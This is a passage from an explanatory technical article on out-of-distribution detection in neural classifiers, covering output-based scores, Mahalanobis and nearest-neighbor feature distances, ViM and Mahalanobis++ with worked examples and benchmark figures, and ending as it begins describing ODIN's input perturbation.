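# Perturbation-based and density-based out-of-distribution detection using a network's internal signals

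## What an out-of-distribution detector can read from a network

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that differ from a neural network's training data. A classifier assigns one of its known classes to every input, even one that belongs to none of them, and the predicted label alone doesn't show when this has happened. An OOD detector gives each input a score, which the surrounding system can use to withhold the prediction or pass the case to a person. Some detectors compute the score from the network's output alone. Others use internal signals, either by measuring how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training data or by changing the input or the activations and measuring how the network responds. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where the task is simplest.

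### New classes and changed conditions

*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, an evaluation of diagnostic image models, tested a skin-lesion classifier trained on melanomas and nevi (ordinary moles). The test included actinic and seborrheic keratoses, two diagnoses absent from the training data, so neither of the classifier's two possible answers could be right. Its confidence on the keratoses was lower than on nevi but about the same as on melanomas. A clinic therefore could not screen out the keratoses by rejecting low-confidence images without also rejecting melanomas.

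The keratoses are a case of semantic shift, in which the test data contain classes that the training data lacked. A melanoma photographed with an unfamiliar camera would be a case of covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. Under the convention set out in *COOkeD* (2025), only semantic shift makes an input OOD. Covariate-shifted inputs still count as in-distribution (ID) because the classifier should handle them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, gives the example of a blurry dog, which a classifier should still recognize as a dog.

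OOD inputs also vary in how hard they are to detect. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from them. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and truck, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. Definitions vary between papers. *COOkeD* uses near-OOD for inputs with only semantic shift and far-OOD for inputs that may also have covariate shift. In medicine, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) treats pathologies missing from the training data as near-OOD and a different imaging modality as far-OOD. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) describes an evaluation that counts unseen diseases as near-OOD and entirely different organs as far-OOD. The keratoses would be near-OOD under any of these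 definitions.

ImageNet has a thousand varied classes, and Zhang and colleagues found no clean way to divide the test sets for it by meaning, so they grouped them by how poorly detectors performed on each. Far-OOD is therefore easier than near-OOD on that benchmark partly because of how the groups were defined.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object to the word "near". A classifier that separates apes from bears may fail on a meerkat, but also on an ape of a breed absent from its training data or on a corrupted photograph. The usual OOD benchmarks leave out the last two, which are closer to the training data than the meerkat is.

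### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier processes an image in stages. The image enters as an array of numbers x. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations, and the last layer before the output layer produces the feature h. The output layer then computes one raw score, or logit, per class:

z = Wh + b

Here W is a matrix with one row of weights for each class, and b is a list of constants. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

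pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class probabilities are all positive and sum to one. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) analyzes ViT-B/16, an image classifier in which h has 768 entries and z has 1,000. A detector can read something at every stage and can also change something at most of them.

| Stage | What a detector can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | Pixel values | Pixels, by adding noise or a small chosen step |
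| Intermediate layers | Activations and statistics of them | Activations, by clipping, pruning or rescaling |
| Feature h | Its position among the training features | The same, just before the output layer |
| Logits z | The largest logit, or a sum over all of them | Their scale, by dividing by a temperature |
| Probabilities p | The largest probability | Nothing useful, since no later stage responds |

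A detector can also use a backward pass through the network to compute the gradient, the rate at which an output changes with a pixel, an activation or a weight.

### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

Every detector reduces what it reads to a single number S(x) and compares it with a threshold. If higher scores mean "more ID", the detector accepts an input whose score reaches the threshold and flags the rest. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) sets the threshold using only ID data, at a level that accepts a high fraction of them. This is the realistic procedure because nobody has a representative sample of the inputs they did not foresee.

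Suppose a detector scores twenty ID images and five OOD images. Eighteen of the ID images score above 0.90, and the other two score 0.60 and 0.40. The OOD images score 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.30. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The eighteen top ID images score higher than all five OOD images, which accounts for 90 of the 100 ID–OOD pairs. The image at 0.60 scores higher than three OOD images and the image at 0.40 scores higher than one, so the AUROC is 94%. Random guessing would give 50%.

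FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images. Here, accepting nineteen of the twenty ID images requires a threshold of 0.60. That threshold also accepts two of the five OOD images, so FPR95 is 40%. The same scores look excellent by the first metric but poor by FPR95.

FPR95 also depends on which class counts as positive. Liu and colleagues treat ID as positive, which gives the FPR95 just computed. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. In the example, the detector must flag all five OOD images to reach 95%, and it then also flags two of the twenty ID images, so the rate is 10%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

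Neither metric depends on how common OOD inputs are. If one in a thousand images a clinic receives is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images will flag about fifty ordinary images for each OOD image.

### Three scores from the output alone

The oldest of the standard baselines is maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed for two jobs at once, finding misclassified inputs and finding OOD ones:

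S(x) = maxₖ pₖ

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, found that MSP copes badly with large numbers of classes. ImageNet contains many classes that look alike, and a perfectly ordinary photograph may split its probability among several of them. Its MSP then falls because the exact label is hard to settle, with nothing unfamiliar about the image. They used the largest logit instead:

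S(x) = maxₖ zₖ

The change raised average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8% on a classifier for 365 kinds of scene. It made almost no difference (90.08% against 90.22%) on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes hardly overlap.

The energy score of Liu and colleagues uses all the logits:

E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

T is the temperature, usually 1, and the detector uses −E(x) so that a higher score again means a more ID-like input. With T = 1, −E(x) lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus the logarithm of the number of classes. The two scores are nearly equal when one logit is much larger than the rest.

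The largest logit and the energy score both depend on the overall level of the logits, which does not affect MSP. Suppose a two-class network produces logits of 9 and 6 for one image and 4 and 1 for another. The gap is 3 in both cases, so MSP is 0.953 for both, but the largest logits are 9 and 4, and the negative energies are 9.05 and 4.05. The logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit plus the energy E(x). Familiar inputs tend to have a high largest logit and a low energy, so adding the two cancels much of the signal. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned softmax confidences of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

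Over six OOD test sets, energy cut that classifier's average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on textures, so the improvement is mostly near one threshold. Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks the probability density of the inputs, because training pushes energy down on the training data. This argument is incomplete, because adding the same constant to every logit of an image changes its energy but leaves its softmax probabilities, and hence the training loss, unchanged. Familiar inputs do tend to have lower energy in trained networks, which is useful, but the loss alone does not guarantee this because it does not determine any input's energy.

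### Why the baselines are hard to beat

All three scores come from one ordinary run of the network and need no training data. MSP has also performed very well at the first of its two original jobs, finding the classifier's own mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores from several research fields that had rarely tested their methods against one another, using ordinary test data, corrupted images, unseen subclasses and new classes. No published method beat the softmax baseline across that range, and the detectors designed for OOD inputs ranked first mainly on far-OOD classes. In some comparisons, however, the best softmax score was an average over fifty runs with random units switched off, so it no longer had the advantage of needing only one run. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, found a similar result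 when they tested nine confidence scores, including softmax, on six medical datasets. None of the more advanced scores consistently beat softmax.

Softmax probabilities can be unreliable measures of confidence and still help detect out-of-distribution inputs, because only their ranking matters for detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. MSP still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher. Bernhardt and colleagues also showed that ranking is what matters, using a simulation that compressed a well-calibrated model's confidences into the range from 0.9 to 1. The confidences became badly wrong, but the AUROC for finding errors stayed at 0.82.

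Ranking can fail because computers round very high probabilities to exactly 1, which creates ties. Jaeger and colleagues found that storing the logits of one CIFAR-10 classifier at 64-bit instead of the usual 32-bit precision raised the AUROC for finding errors from 85.85% to 94.90%. Rounding may partly explain some published improvements over MSP.

However, finding errors and finding OOD inputs are different tasks, and success at one can interfere with the other. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that had the same architecture but were trained differently. At telling correct from incorrect predictions on ID images, MSP reached an AUROC of 84.75%. A detector based on distance to the nearest training features reached 63.15%, and GRAM, which uses statistics of activations from many layers, reached 50.03%, which is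 chance level. At separating ID images from OOD ones, MSP scored 90.72% on ID images the classifier got right but 67.70% on those it got wrong, while GRAM scored about 89.7% on both. MSP largely measures how easy an image is for the classifier, so it gives hard ID images scores similar to those of OOD images.

### Confidence without a right answer

A deeper problem with output-based scores is that softmax divides a total probability of one among the known classes, with no option for "none of these". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier of cats and dogs that receives an airplane. If the airplane has some property that separates cats from dogs, the classifier can assign it to one of them with high confidence, though it resembles neither. They distinguish label uncertainty, which is about which known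 class an input belongs to, from OOD uncertainty, which is about whether the input comes from the training distribution at all. Output-based scores measure label uncertainty but are used as a stand-in for OOD uncertainty.

Because output-based scores measure uncertainty about the label, they can mistake ID images for OOD images and OOD images for ID ones. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the network is rightly unsure of the label even though the image is ID. When Li and colleagues tried to separate such photographs from OOD images, output-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, produced confidence levels indistinguishable from those of ordinary images. Across 14 models, the average FPR95 of four output-based scores (MSP, maximum logit, energy and entropy) was above 60%. Energy and maximum logit therefore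 share this problem with MSP, though they may correct other flaws in it.

Distance from the training data does not prevent overconfidence either. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks almost always gives high-confidence predictions on such distant inputs. These networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative activations with zero, which makes them piecewise linear. Their input space divides into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. An input moved far enough in one direction eventually stays in a single region, where the gaps between logits typically grow without limit and the largest softmax probability approaches 1. Real images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem does not determine the network's confidence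 on any particular photograph, but it removes any general reason to expect confidence to fall as inputs become less like the training data.

Computing a score from h discards some of the information that a detector might use. Shin and Kim note that MSP compresses the whole feature into one number, so at any given h, a small change alters MSP only if it has a component along one particular direction. In ViT-B/16, small changes along the other 767 of 768 dimensions have no first-order effect. Information can also be lost earlier, when W maps h to the logits. In a two-class network with a 512-number feature, W has only two rows, so at least 510 independent directions of change in h leave both logits unchanged. An out-of-distribution input could differ from every training image along those directions, and no score computed from the logits would reflect the difference.

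### Two ways of looking inside

Density-based detectors use the feature h. They record where the training data lie in feature space and score a new input by its distance from them or by their estimated density around it. One common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, which measures distance in units of the data's own spread in each direction. Another is the distance to the k-th nearest training feature. These detectors can therefore flag an input even when its logits look normal. They assume, but cannot check, that the backbone, the part of the network that produces h, maps foreign inputs to different places in feature space than familiar ones.

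Perturbation-based detectors change the input or the activations and use the network's response in the score. They assume that the network responds differently to familiar and foreign inputs. ODIN, an early example, adds a small chosen perturbation to the image, divides the logits by a temperature and then takes the maximum softmax probability. Activation-reshaping methods such as ReAct only just fit this definition, because they change the network's internal state but do not compare the results before and after. ReAct clips unusually large activations and then computes an ordinary output-based score, often energy, from the clipped activations.

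Authors draw these boundaries differently. Li and colleagues divide detectors into feature-based and logit-based ones, with hybrids between them, and have no separate category for perturbation. Krumpl and colleagues use five groups and put ODIN with MSP among the methods based on the classifier's output. They call ReAct a "model enhancement" method in their literature review and a hybrid when reporting their experiments. A family's name therefore doesn't reliably show what a detector computes.

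Many detectors belong to more than one family. The best-known Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues published in 2018, measures distance but also perturbs the input with small controlled noise (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*). Shin and Kim combine MSP with a nearest-neighbor distance, computed on the part of the feature that remains after they remove its main directions of variation. Li and colleagues simply added a normalized Mahalanobis score to a normalized MSP. The combined score helped some models recognize textures but gave no clear advantage on two other OOD test sets.

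## Measuring distance or density in feature space

Whether an input is novel depends on the training data. A photograph of a keratosis is novel to a classifier trained only on melanomas and nevi, but not to one also trained on keratoses, and the photograph alone isn't enough to tell which case applies. This is the best argument for density-based detectors, which compare the features of each new input with those of the training data. A classifier's weights also depend on the training data, but they are trained to distinguish the known classes, and much of what the training images have in common doesn't help with that.

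An ideal detector would rank inputs by the ratio of their density among ID data to their density among OOD data. The OOD density is not known in advance, but if OOD inputs were spread evenly over feature space, it would be constant, and ranking by ID density alone would work just as well. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, proved a result of this kind for a nearest-neighbor detector, assuming that OOD features fall evenly over the regions where ID features are rare. Real OOD inputs need not meet this assumption, and a group of them may well lie where ID features are common.

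Estimating the density of raw inputs is unreliable. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) point out in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* that generative models can assign OOD inputs a higher likelihood than their own training data. The detectors below use the feature h instead.

### The class-conditional Mahalanobis detector

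Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. Their detector needs a trained classifier and its labeled training data, and its core has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and average the features of each class k. This gives the class mean μₖ.
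2. Subtract from each training feature the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix V from all the differences. V records how much features vary within a class in each direction, and which entries vary together.
3. For a new input with feature h, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean:

   Dₖ(h) = (h − μₖ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

4. Keep the smallest distance and reverse its sign, so that a higher score means a more ID-like input:

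   S(x) = −minₖ Dₖ(h)

The inverse matrix V⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where training features vary little. All classes share V because there is rarely enough data to estimate a separate matrix for each class. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, h has 2,048 entries, but ImageNet has only about a thousand training images per class. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer samples than dimensions has no inverse.

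Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its link with softmax. Multiplying out the distance gives

Dₖ(h) = hᵀV⁻¹h − 2μₖᵀV⁻¹h + μₖᵀV⁻¹μₖ

If class k is Gaussian, its log density at h is −½Dₖ(h) plus a constant. The term hᵀV⁻¹h in Dₖ(h) is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves a linear function of h, like a logit. Equally common Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier. But a softmax classifier can also work well on features that are not Gaussian, so its success does not show that the features are Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues claim only that they "might" be. The softmax probabilities also omit the canceled term, which grows as h moves away from the origin in any direction, including directions that leave every class probability unchanged.

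As evidence for the model, they classified test images by the nearest class mean and matched the softmax accuracy on three datasets. This is better evidence for the class means than for the Gaussian shape, because classification depends only on which mean is nearest. OOD detection depends on the distance to that mean.

### Where distance and confidence disagree

Suppose h has two coordinates and there are two classes, with means (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The shared covariance is diag(1, 0.04), so within each class the standard deviation is 1 along the first coordinate and 0.2 along the second. The logits are 2x and −2x, where x is the first coordinate. These are the logits the Gaussian model implies, apart from a constant that cancels in the softmax.

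Point A, at (2, 0), lies on a class mean. Its logits are 4 and −4, its softmax confidence is 0.9997, and its squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean is 0. Point B, at (2, 1), has the same first coordinate and therefore the same logits and confidence. But it is five standard deviations from the class mean along the second coordinate, so its squared distance is 1/0.04 = 25. In two dimensions, 95% of the points in a Gaussian class lie within a squared distance of 5.99 from its mean, so the Mahalanobis detector flags B. Any score computed from the logits is the same for A and B.

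Point C, at (0, 0), is halfway between the classes. Both logits are 0, so its confidence is 0.5, the lowest possible with two classes. Its squared distance to either mean is 4, which is below the cutoff, so the Mahalanobis detector accepts it. Only the softmax score flags it, which is correct if C is a foreign object but a false alarm if C is an ordinary image with an uncertain label, and C's position is not enough to tell which it is.

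*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that produced images like B. It altered images drastically while changing h only in directions that do not affect the logits. The results resembled none of the training images, yet the classifier remained confident.

### Perturbation and extra layers in the original detector

Before scoring an image, Lee and colleagues also changed every pixel slightly in the direction that reduced the distance to the nearest class mean. They found that this change separated ID from OOD images better. Their detector computed a distance at several layers and added these distances together using learned weights.

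Their ablation measured the effect of these additions on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD images.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.53% | 89.88% |
| ODIN | 13.45% | 96.65% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 45.49% | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis with input perturbation | 7.74% | 98.30% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 8.55% | 98.37% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.58% | 99.14% |

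The distance alone performed better than MSP but clearly worse than ODIN. Most of the detector's advantage came from the additions, which needed tuning. Lee and colleagues chose the size of the perturbation and the layer weights using 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they tested on. When they tuned with artificially perturbed training images instead, FPR95 rose from 3.6% to 24.2%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it rose from 8.1% to 58.1%.

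Most later work uses only the last layer. Wang and colleagues tested BiT, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and found that including lower layers reduced the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC to 56%, far below MSP's. *MM++* (2026) uses several layers but first scales every feature to length one, because features from different layers differ greatly in size. It also uses shrinkage, which pulls an estimated covariance matrix toward a simpler one so that the detector can invert it reliably.

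### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The plain distance works well on far-OOD inputs but often fails on near-OOD ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, using CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data. They split the squared distance into a sum with one term for each independent direction of variation in V. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, OOD images lay clearly farther out than ID images. In the remaining directions the two groups were similar, but there were so many of these directions that their terms together outweighed the useful ones. The plain distance had an AUROC of 75.0%.

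Their remedy adds a second Gaussian, fitted to all the training features without regard to class. If D₀ is the squared distance to this background Gaussian, the relative distance is

RDₖ(h) = Dₖ(h) − D₀(h)

and the detector again takes the smallest value over the classes. Directions in which the classes do not differ contribute about equally to both distances, so they cancel. The AUROC rose to 81.1%. In a simulation where OOD points differed from ID points along a single coordinate, it rose from 83.1% to 100%.

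The two-class example shows a drawback of the subtraction. With equally common classes, the background Gaussian has mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(5, 0.04), because the gap between the class means adds 4 to the variance of the first coordinate. D₀ is then 0.8 at A, 25.8 at B and 0 at C. The relative distance is −0.8 at both A and B, so it no longer separates them. At C it is 4, higher than for about 99.9% of ID points. On these three points the relative distance behaves like softmax. It relies on novelty appearing in the directions that separate the known classes, which is more plausible for an unfamiliar breed of dog than for an X-ray.

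Ren and colleagues found that the relative distance helped most when training had not adapted the features to the task. In one test, the OOD data were requests to a virtual assistant that fell outside its supported topics. With BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 75.5% to 92.0%. After they fine-tuned BERT on the ID requests, the plain distance reached 97.9% and the relative one 97.6%. They attribute this to fine-tuning removing features that do not help to separate the classes, which leaves little to subtract. DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria were an exception. After fine-tuning, the plain distance still reached only 55.9%, against 72.0% for the relative one. Better classification also does not guarantee better detection with the plain distance. When they trained a smaller network from scratch on the same sequences, its test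 accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% while the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66.2% to 53.1%.

The background distance can also serve as a detector by itself, and it needs no class labels. Barkley and colleagues applied it to the features of pretrained vision and language models. As the models grew, the gap between it and a better-performing, more elaborate score based on diffusion models became negligible. However, a single Gaussian can describe separate classes poorly. In the example, C lies exactly at the Gaussian's center, so it would count as the most familiar point.

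### Nearest neighbors and Gaussian mixtures

Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian model. They applied a statistical test of normality to the features of each class and rejected normality for every class. With so much data, such a test can reject normality because of a harmless deviation, so the result does not show how much the deviation matters for detection. Their detector scales the training features and the new feature to length one, computes the Euclidean distance from the new feature to each training feature, and uses the k-th smallest distance as the OOD score. This score is low where training features are dense. The method makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but it does assume that Euclidean distance, which weights every direction equally, is meaningful.

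Scaling the features was essential. Without it, FPR95 on one ImageNet model rose by 61 percentage points. That model's ID features were longer than its OOD features, and long vectors tend to lie far apart even when they point in similar directions, so ID images seemed isolated.

The choice of k depends on how many training features the detector stores. Sun and colleagues used the 1,000th nearest neighbor when they stored features from the whole ImageNet training set, and the 10th when they stored features from a random 1% of it. The results hardly changed.

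On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the nearest-neighbor score had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 58.4% for energy and 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. However, its AUROC was lower than that of energy (84.4% against 86.2%), and its advantage in FPR95 came entirely from the textures test set, where its FPR95 was 10.9%, against 53.7% for energy. Energy did better on the other three test sets. Training the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, reduced the nearest-neighbor FPR95 to 38.5%, so the quality of the features evidently mattered at least as much as the choice of distance.

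Gaussian mixtures keep the Gaussian shape and relax other parts of the model. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives each class its own covariance as well as its own mean, then adds up the class densities:

q(h) = Σₖ q(h | k) q(k)

q(k) is the share of training data in class k. The sum replaces the minimum distance, so a point between two classes gets some density from both. If each class in the example keeps the same covariance, then relative to the density at A, the density is 27% at C and about four millionths at B. A mixture therefore accepts C and rejects B, as the minimum distance did. The mixture's separate covariances help when some classes vary more than others, but they require more data per class.

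This detector also requires training with spectral normalization, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input. Together with connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, spectral normalization keeps distances between features roughly in proportion to distances between inputs, according to *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation. The aim is to prevent feature collapse. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that attempts to use Gaussian mixtures as post-hoc detectors at ImageNet scale had not yet succeeded.

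### ViM, a hybrid of features and logits

ViM (virtual-logit matching) is motivated by the two kinds of failure in the A, B and C example. It converts the unusual part of h into an extra logit for an imaginary OOD class, which softmax then compares with the logits of the known classes.

The detector first moves the origin of feature space so that the constants b drop out of the logits. It then finds the directions in which the training features are largest on average, keeping 1,000 of them for BiT. These directions span the principal space. The residual r is the part of a feature that lies outside it, and a long residual means that h contains something rare in the training data. ViM multiplies the residual's length by a constant α, chosen so that the virtual logit has the same average over the training images as the largest real logit. The score is the softmax probability of the virtual class.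 It ranks inputs in the same order as

α‖r‖ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

which is the scaled residual plus the energy score at temperature 1. ViM assumes that ID features lie close to a flat, lower-dimensional space, and it needs neither class labels nor a Gaussian model.

Wang and colleagues' results on BiT show the same split between feature and logit scores. The table gives AUROC on four sets of OOD images for ImageNet. OpenImage-O contains varied photographs that people checked one by one, iNaturalist contains plants and animals, and ImageNet-O contains images selected to fool classifiers.

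| Score | Textures | ImageNet-O | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.80% | 57.12% | 87.92% | 84.16% | 77.25% |
| Energy | 81.09% | 63.59% | 84.47% | 84.77% | 78.48% |
| Residual alone | 97.66% | 81.57% | 76.76% | 80.58% | 84.14% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.33% | 80.37% | 85.70% | 83.10% | 86.62% |
| ViM | 98.92% | 83.87% | 89.30% | 91.54% | 90.91% |

The residual alone does very well on textures but worse than MSP on iNaturalist. ViM beats both of the scores it combines on all four test sets, although two other scores beat it on iNaturalist. The iNaturalist images have the shortest residuals, so the virtual logit contributes less there. The advantage also shrank on a ViT-B/16 network pretrained on many more categories, where ViM averaged 96.2%, the Mahalanobis distance 96.0% and energy 94.9%.

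A hybrid score can miss inputs that one of its parts would detect. In the two-class example with a one-dimensional principal space, α is about 25, and the ViM score is 0.02 at A, nearly 1 at B and 0.33 at C. An ordinary ID point with an average residual scores about 0.5, because its virtual logit is about as large as its largest real logit. ViM therefore flags B but accepts C, which has no residual.

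*MahaVar* (2026) reintroduces class information without using the logits. It scores an input by its distance to the nearest class plus a term for how much its distances to the different classes vary. In the example, the squared distances to the two means are 0 and 16 at A, 25 and 41 at B, and 4 and 4 at C. Their variance is 64 at both A and B but 0 at C. A score that uses the minimum and the variance can therefore separate B and C from A.

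### Feature length and the Gaussian assumption

The Mahalanobis detector assumes that the features of each class are Gaussian and that every class has the same covariance. Networks differ greatly in how well they fit these assumptions and in how well the detector performs on their features. Müller and Hein compared two image classifiers on NINCO, a set of OOD images from which people had removed anything belonging to an ImageNet class. A SwinV2 network with 87.1% accuracy had an FPR95 of 58.2%, while a less accurate ViT (84.5%) had an FPR95 of 31.3%.

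Müller and Hein propose the length of the features, ‖h‖, as the explanation. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all points have about the same length, since the random deviations in hundreds of directions average out. They drew artificial features from the Gaussians fitted to the SwinV2 network's features and compared them with the real ones. The real lengths varied much more, within and between classes. The covariances of individual classes also differed strongly from the shared one. The ViT that performed well came close to satisfying both assumptions.

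On SwinV2, long features received high OOD scores and short ones low scores, whether the image was ID or OOD. An image that barely activates the network can even count as more typical than the average training image. Over the training data, the squared distance of a feature from its own class mean averages to the number of dimensions, which is 1,024 for this network. A feature of length zero has squared distance μₖᵀV⁻¹μₖ from the mean of class k, and it counts as more typical than average if that is below 1,024 for any class. Plain black or single-color images often produce such short features, which explains why the detector can accept them. Müller and Hein also found that artificially lengthening the features of OOD images improved detection and shortening them made it worse, so length affects the score directly.

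Mahalanobis++ divides every feature by its length:

h′ = h / ‖h‖

Mahalanobis++ scales each feature vector to length one before estimating the class means and the covariance, and again when scoring a new input. The scaled features lie on a sphere, so they cannot be exactly Gaussian, but a Gaussian model fits them better than it fits the original features. On SwinV2, normalization reduced a measure of how far class variances depart from the shared variance from 0.26 to 0.12, and reduced FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. In 17 tests on simple synthetic images, where failure meant accepting at least 10% of the images, the unnormalized detector failed 10 and Mahalanobis++ failed none.

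Müller and Hein then tested 44 publicly available ImageNet models, ranging from ResNets to large vision transformers. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the models, both across five OOD test sets and for NINCO, one of the five, alone.

| Score | Five test sets | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% | 58.9% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 58.6% |
| k-nearest neighbors | 48.9% | 61.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 54.9% |
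| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 42.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9% | 43.2% |

Normalizing the features improved the Mahalanobis distance on 41 of the 44 models, and Mahalanobis++ was the best detector tested on 30. One extreme case, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, accounts for more than one point of the 7.6-point average improvement in FPR95. On that model, FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. The nearest-neighbor score also uses normalized features but did worse than even the unnormalized Mahalanobis distance, which suggests that weighting directions by their variance helps once the network is good enough.

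Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a particular mix of data augmentation and regularization that had already produced well-behaved feature lengths. Discarding the length made detection slightly worse on the larger of them, raising FPR95 from 21.0% to 23.9%.

However, a closer fit to the ID data does not always improve detection. Li and colleagues started with the Gaussian mixture behind the Mahalanobis detector, fitted to ResNet-50 features, and gradually replaced its covariance with the identity matrix, which ignores the data's spread. The model fit ID test images less and less well, yet its AUROC on a set of new object classes rose steadily. This is consistent with the argument from density ratios, because the likelihood of ID images does not indicate where OOD images will fall. Normalization probably helps because it removes feature length, which had led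 to images being ranked wrongly, rather than simply because it improves the fit.

Even Mahalanobis++ leaves many near-OOD images undetected. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 ImageNet validation images that belong to none of the dataset's classes. Mahalanobis++ or its relative version was the best detector on six of eight supervised networks, but the lowest FPR95 on any of the eight was 64.4%.

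## Perturbing the input and watching the score

A distance in feature space describes where an image's features lie, but not how the classifier's output changes when the image changes slightly. Two images with the same score can respond very differently to such a change. The best argument for using this response as a signal is that a classifier learns from thousands of similar images, so training shapes its output around familiar images as well as at them. Training doesn't control the output around unfamiliar images, so a small change may reveal that an image is unfamiliar even when its original score looks normal.

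In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, for example, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) made 25 noisy copies each of a CIFAR-10 photograph and an OOD photograph. They scored the copies with GEN, an output-based score that measures how evenly the network spreads probability over the most likely classes. The two median scores were similar, but the scores of the OOD copies varied much more.

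However, this argument doesn't determine whether the network should respond more strongly to perturbations of ID or OOD images. Training might flatten the output around ID images, because nearby images usually have the same label. It might also make the output steeper there, because the network has learned to respond to the patterns those images contain. ODIN relies on a stronger response for ID images, while two later detectors, PRO and ROSS, rely on a stronger response for OOD images.

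### ODIN raises the confidence

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, combined a high softmax temperature with a small change to the image. ODIN has four steps:

1. Run the image x through the network, divide the logits by a temperature T, and take the largest softmax probability:

   S(x; T) = maxₖ exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

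2. Compute the gradient g of log S(x; T) with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the probability:

   x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

4. Run x′ through the network and use S(x′; T) as the score.

ODIN's perturbation step comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a classifier fail by lowering the probability of the correct class. ODIN instead raises the probability of the class the network already favors, so it needs no label.

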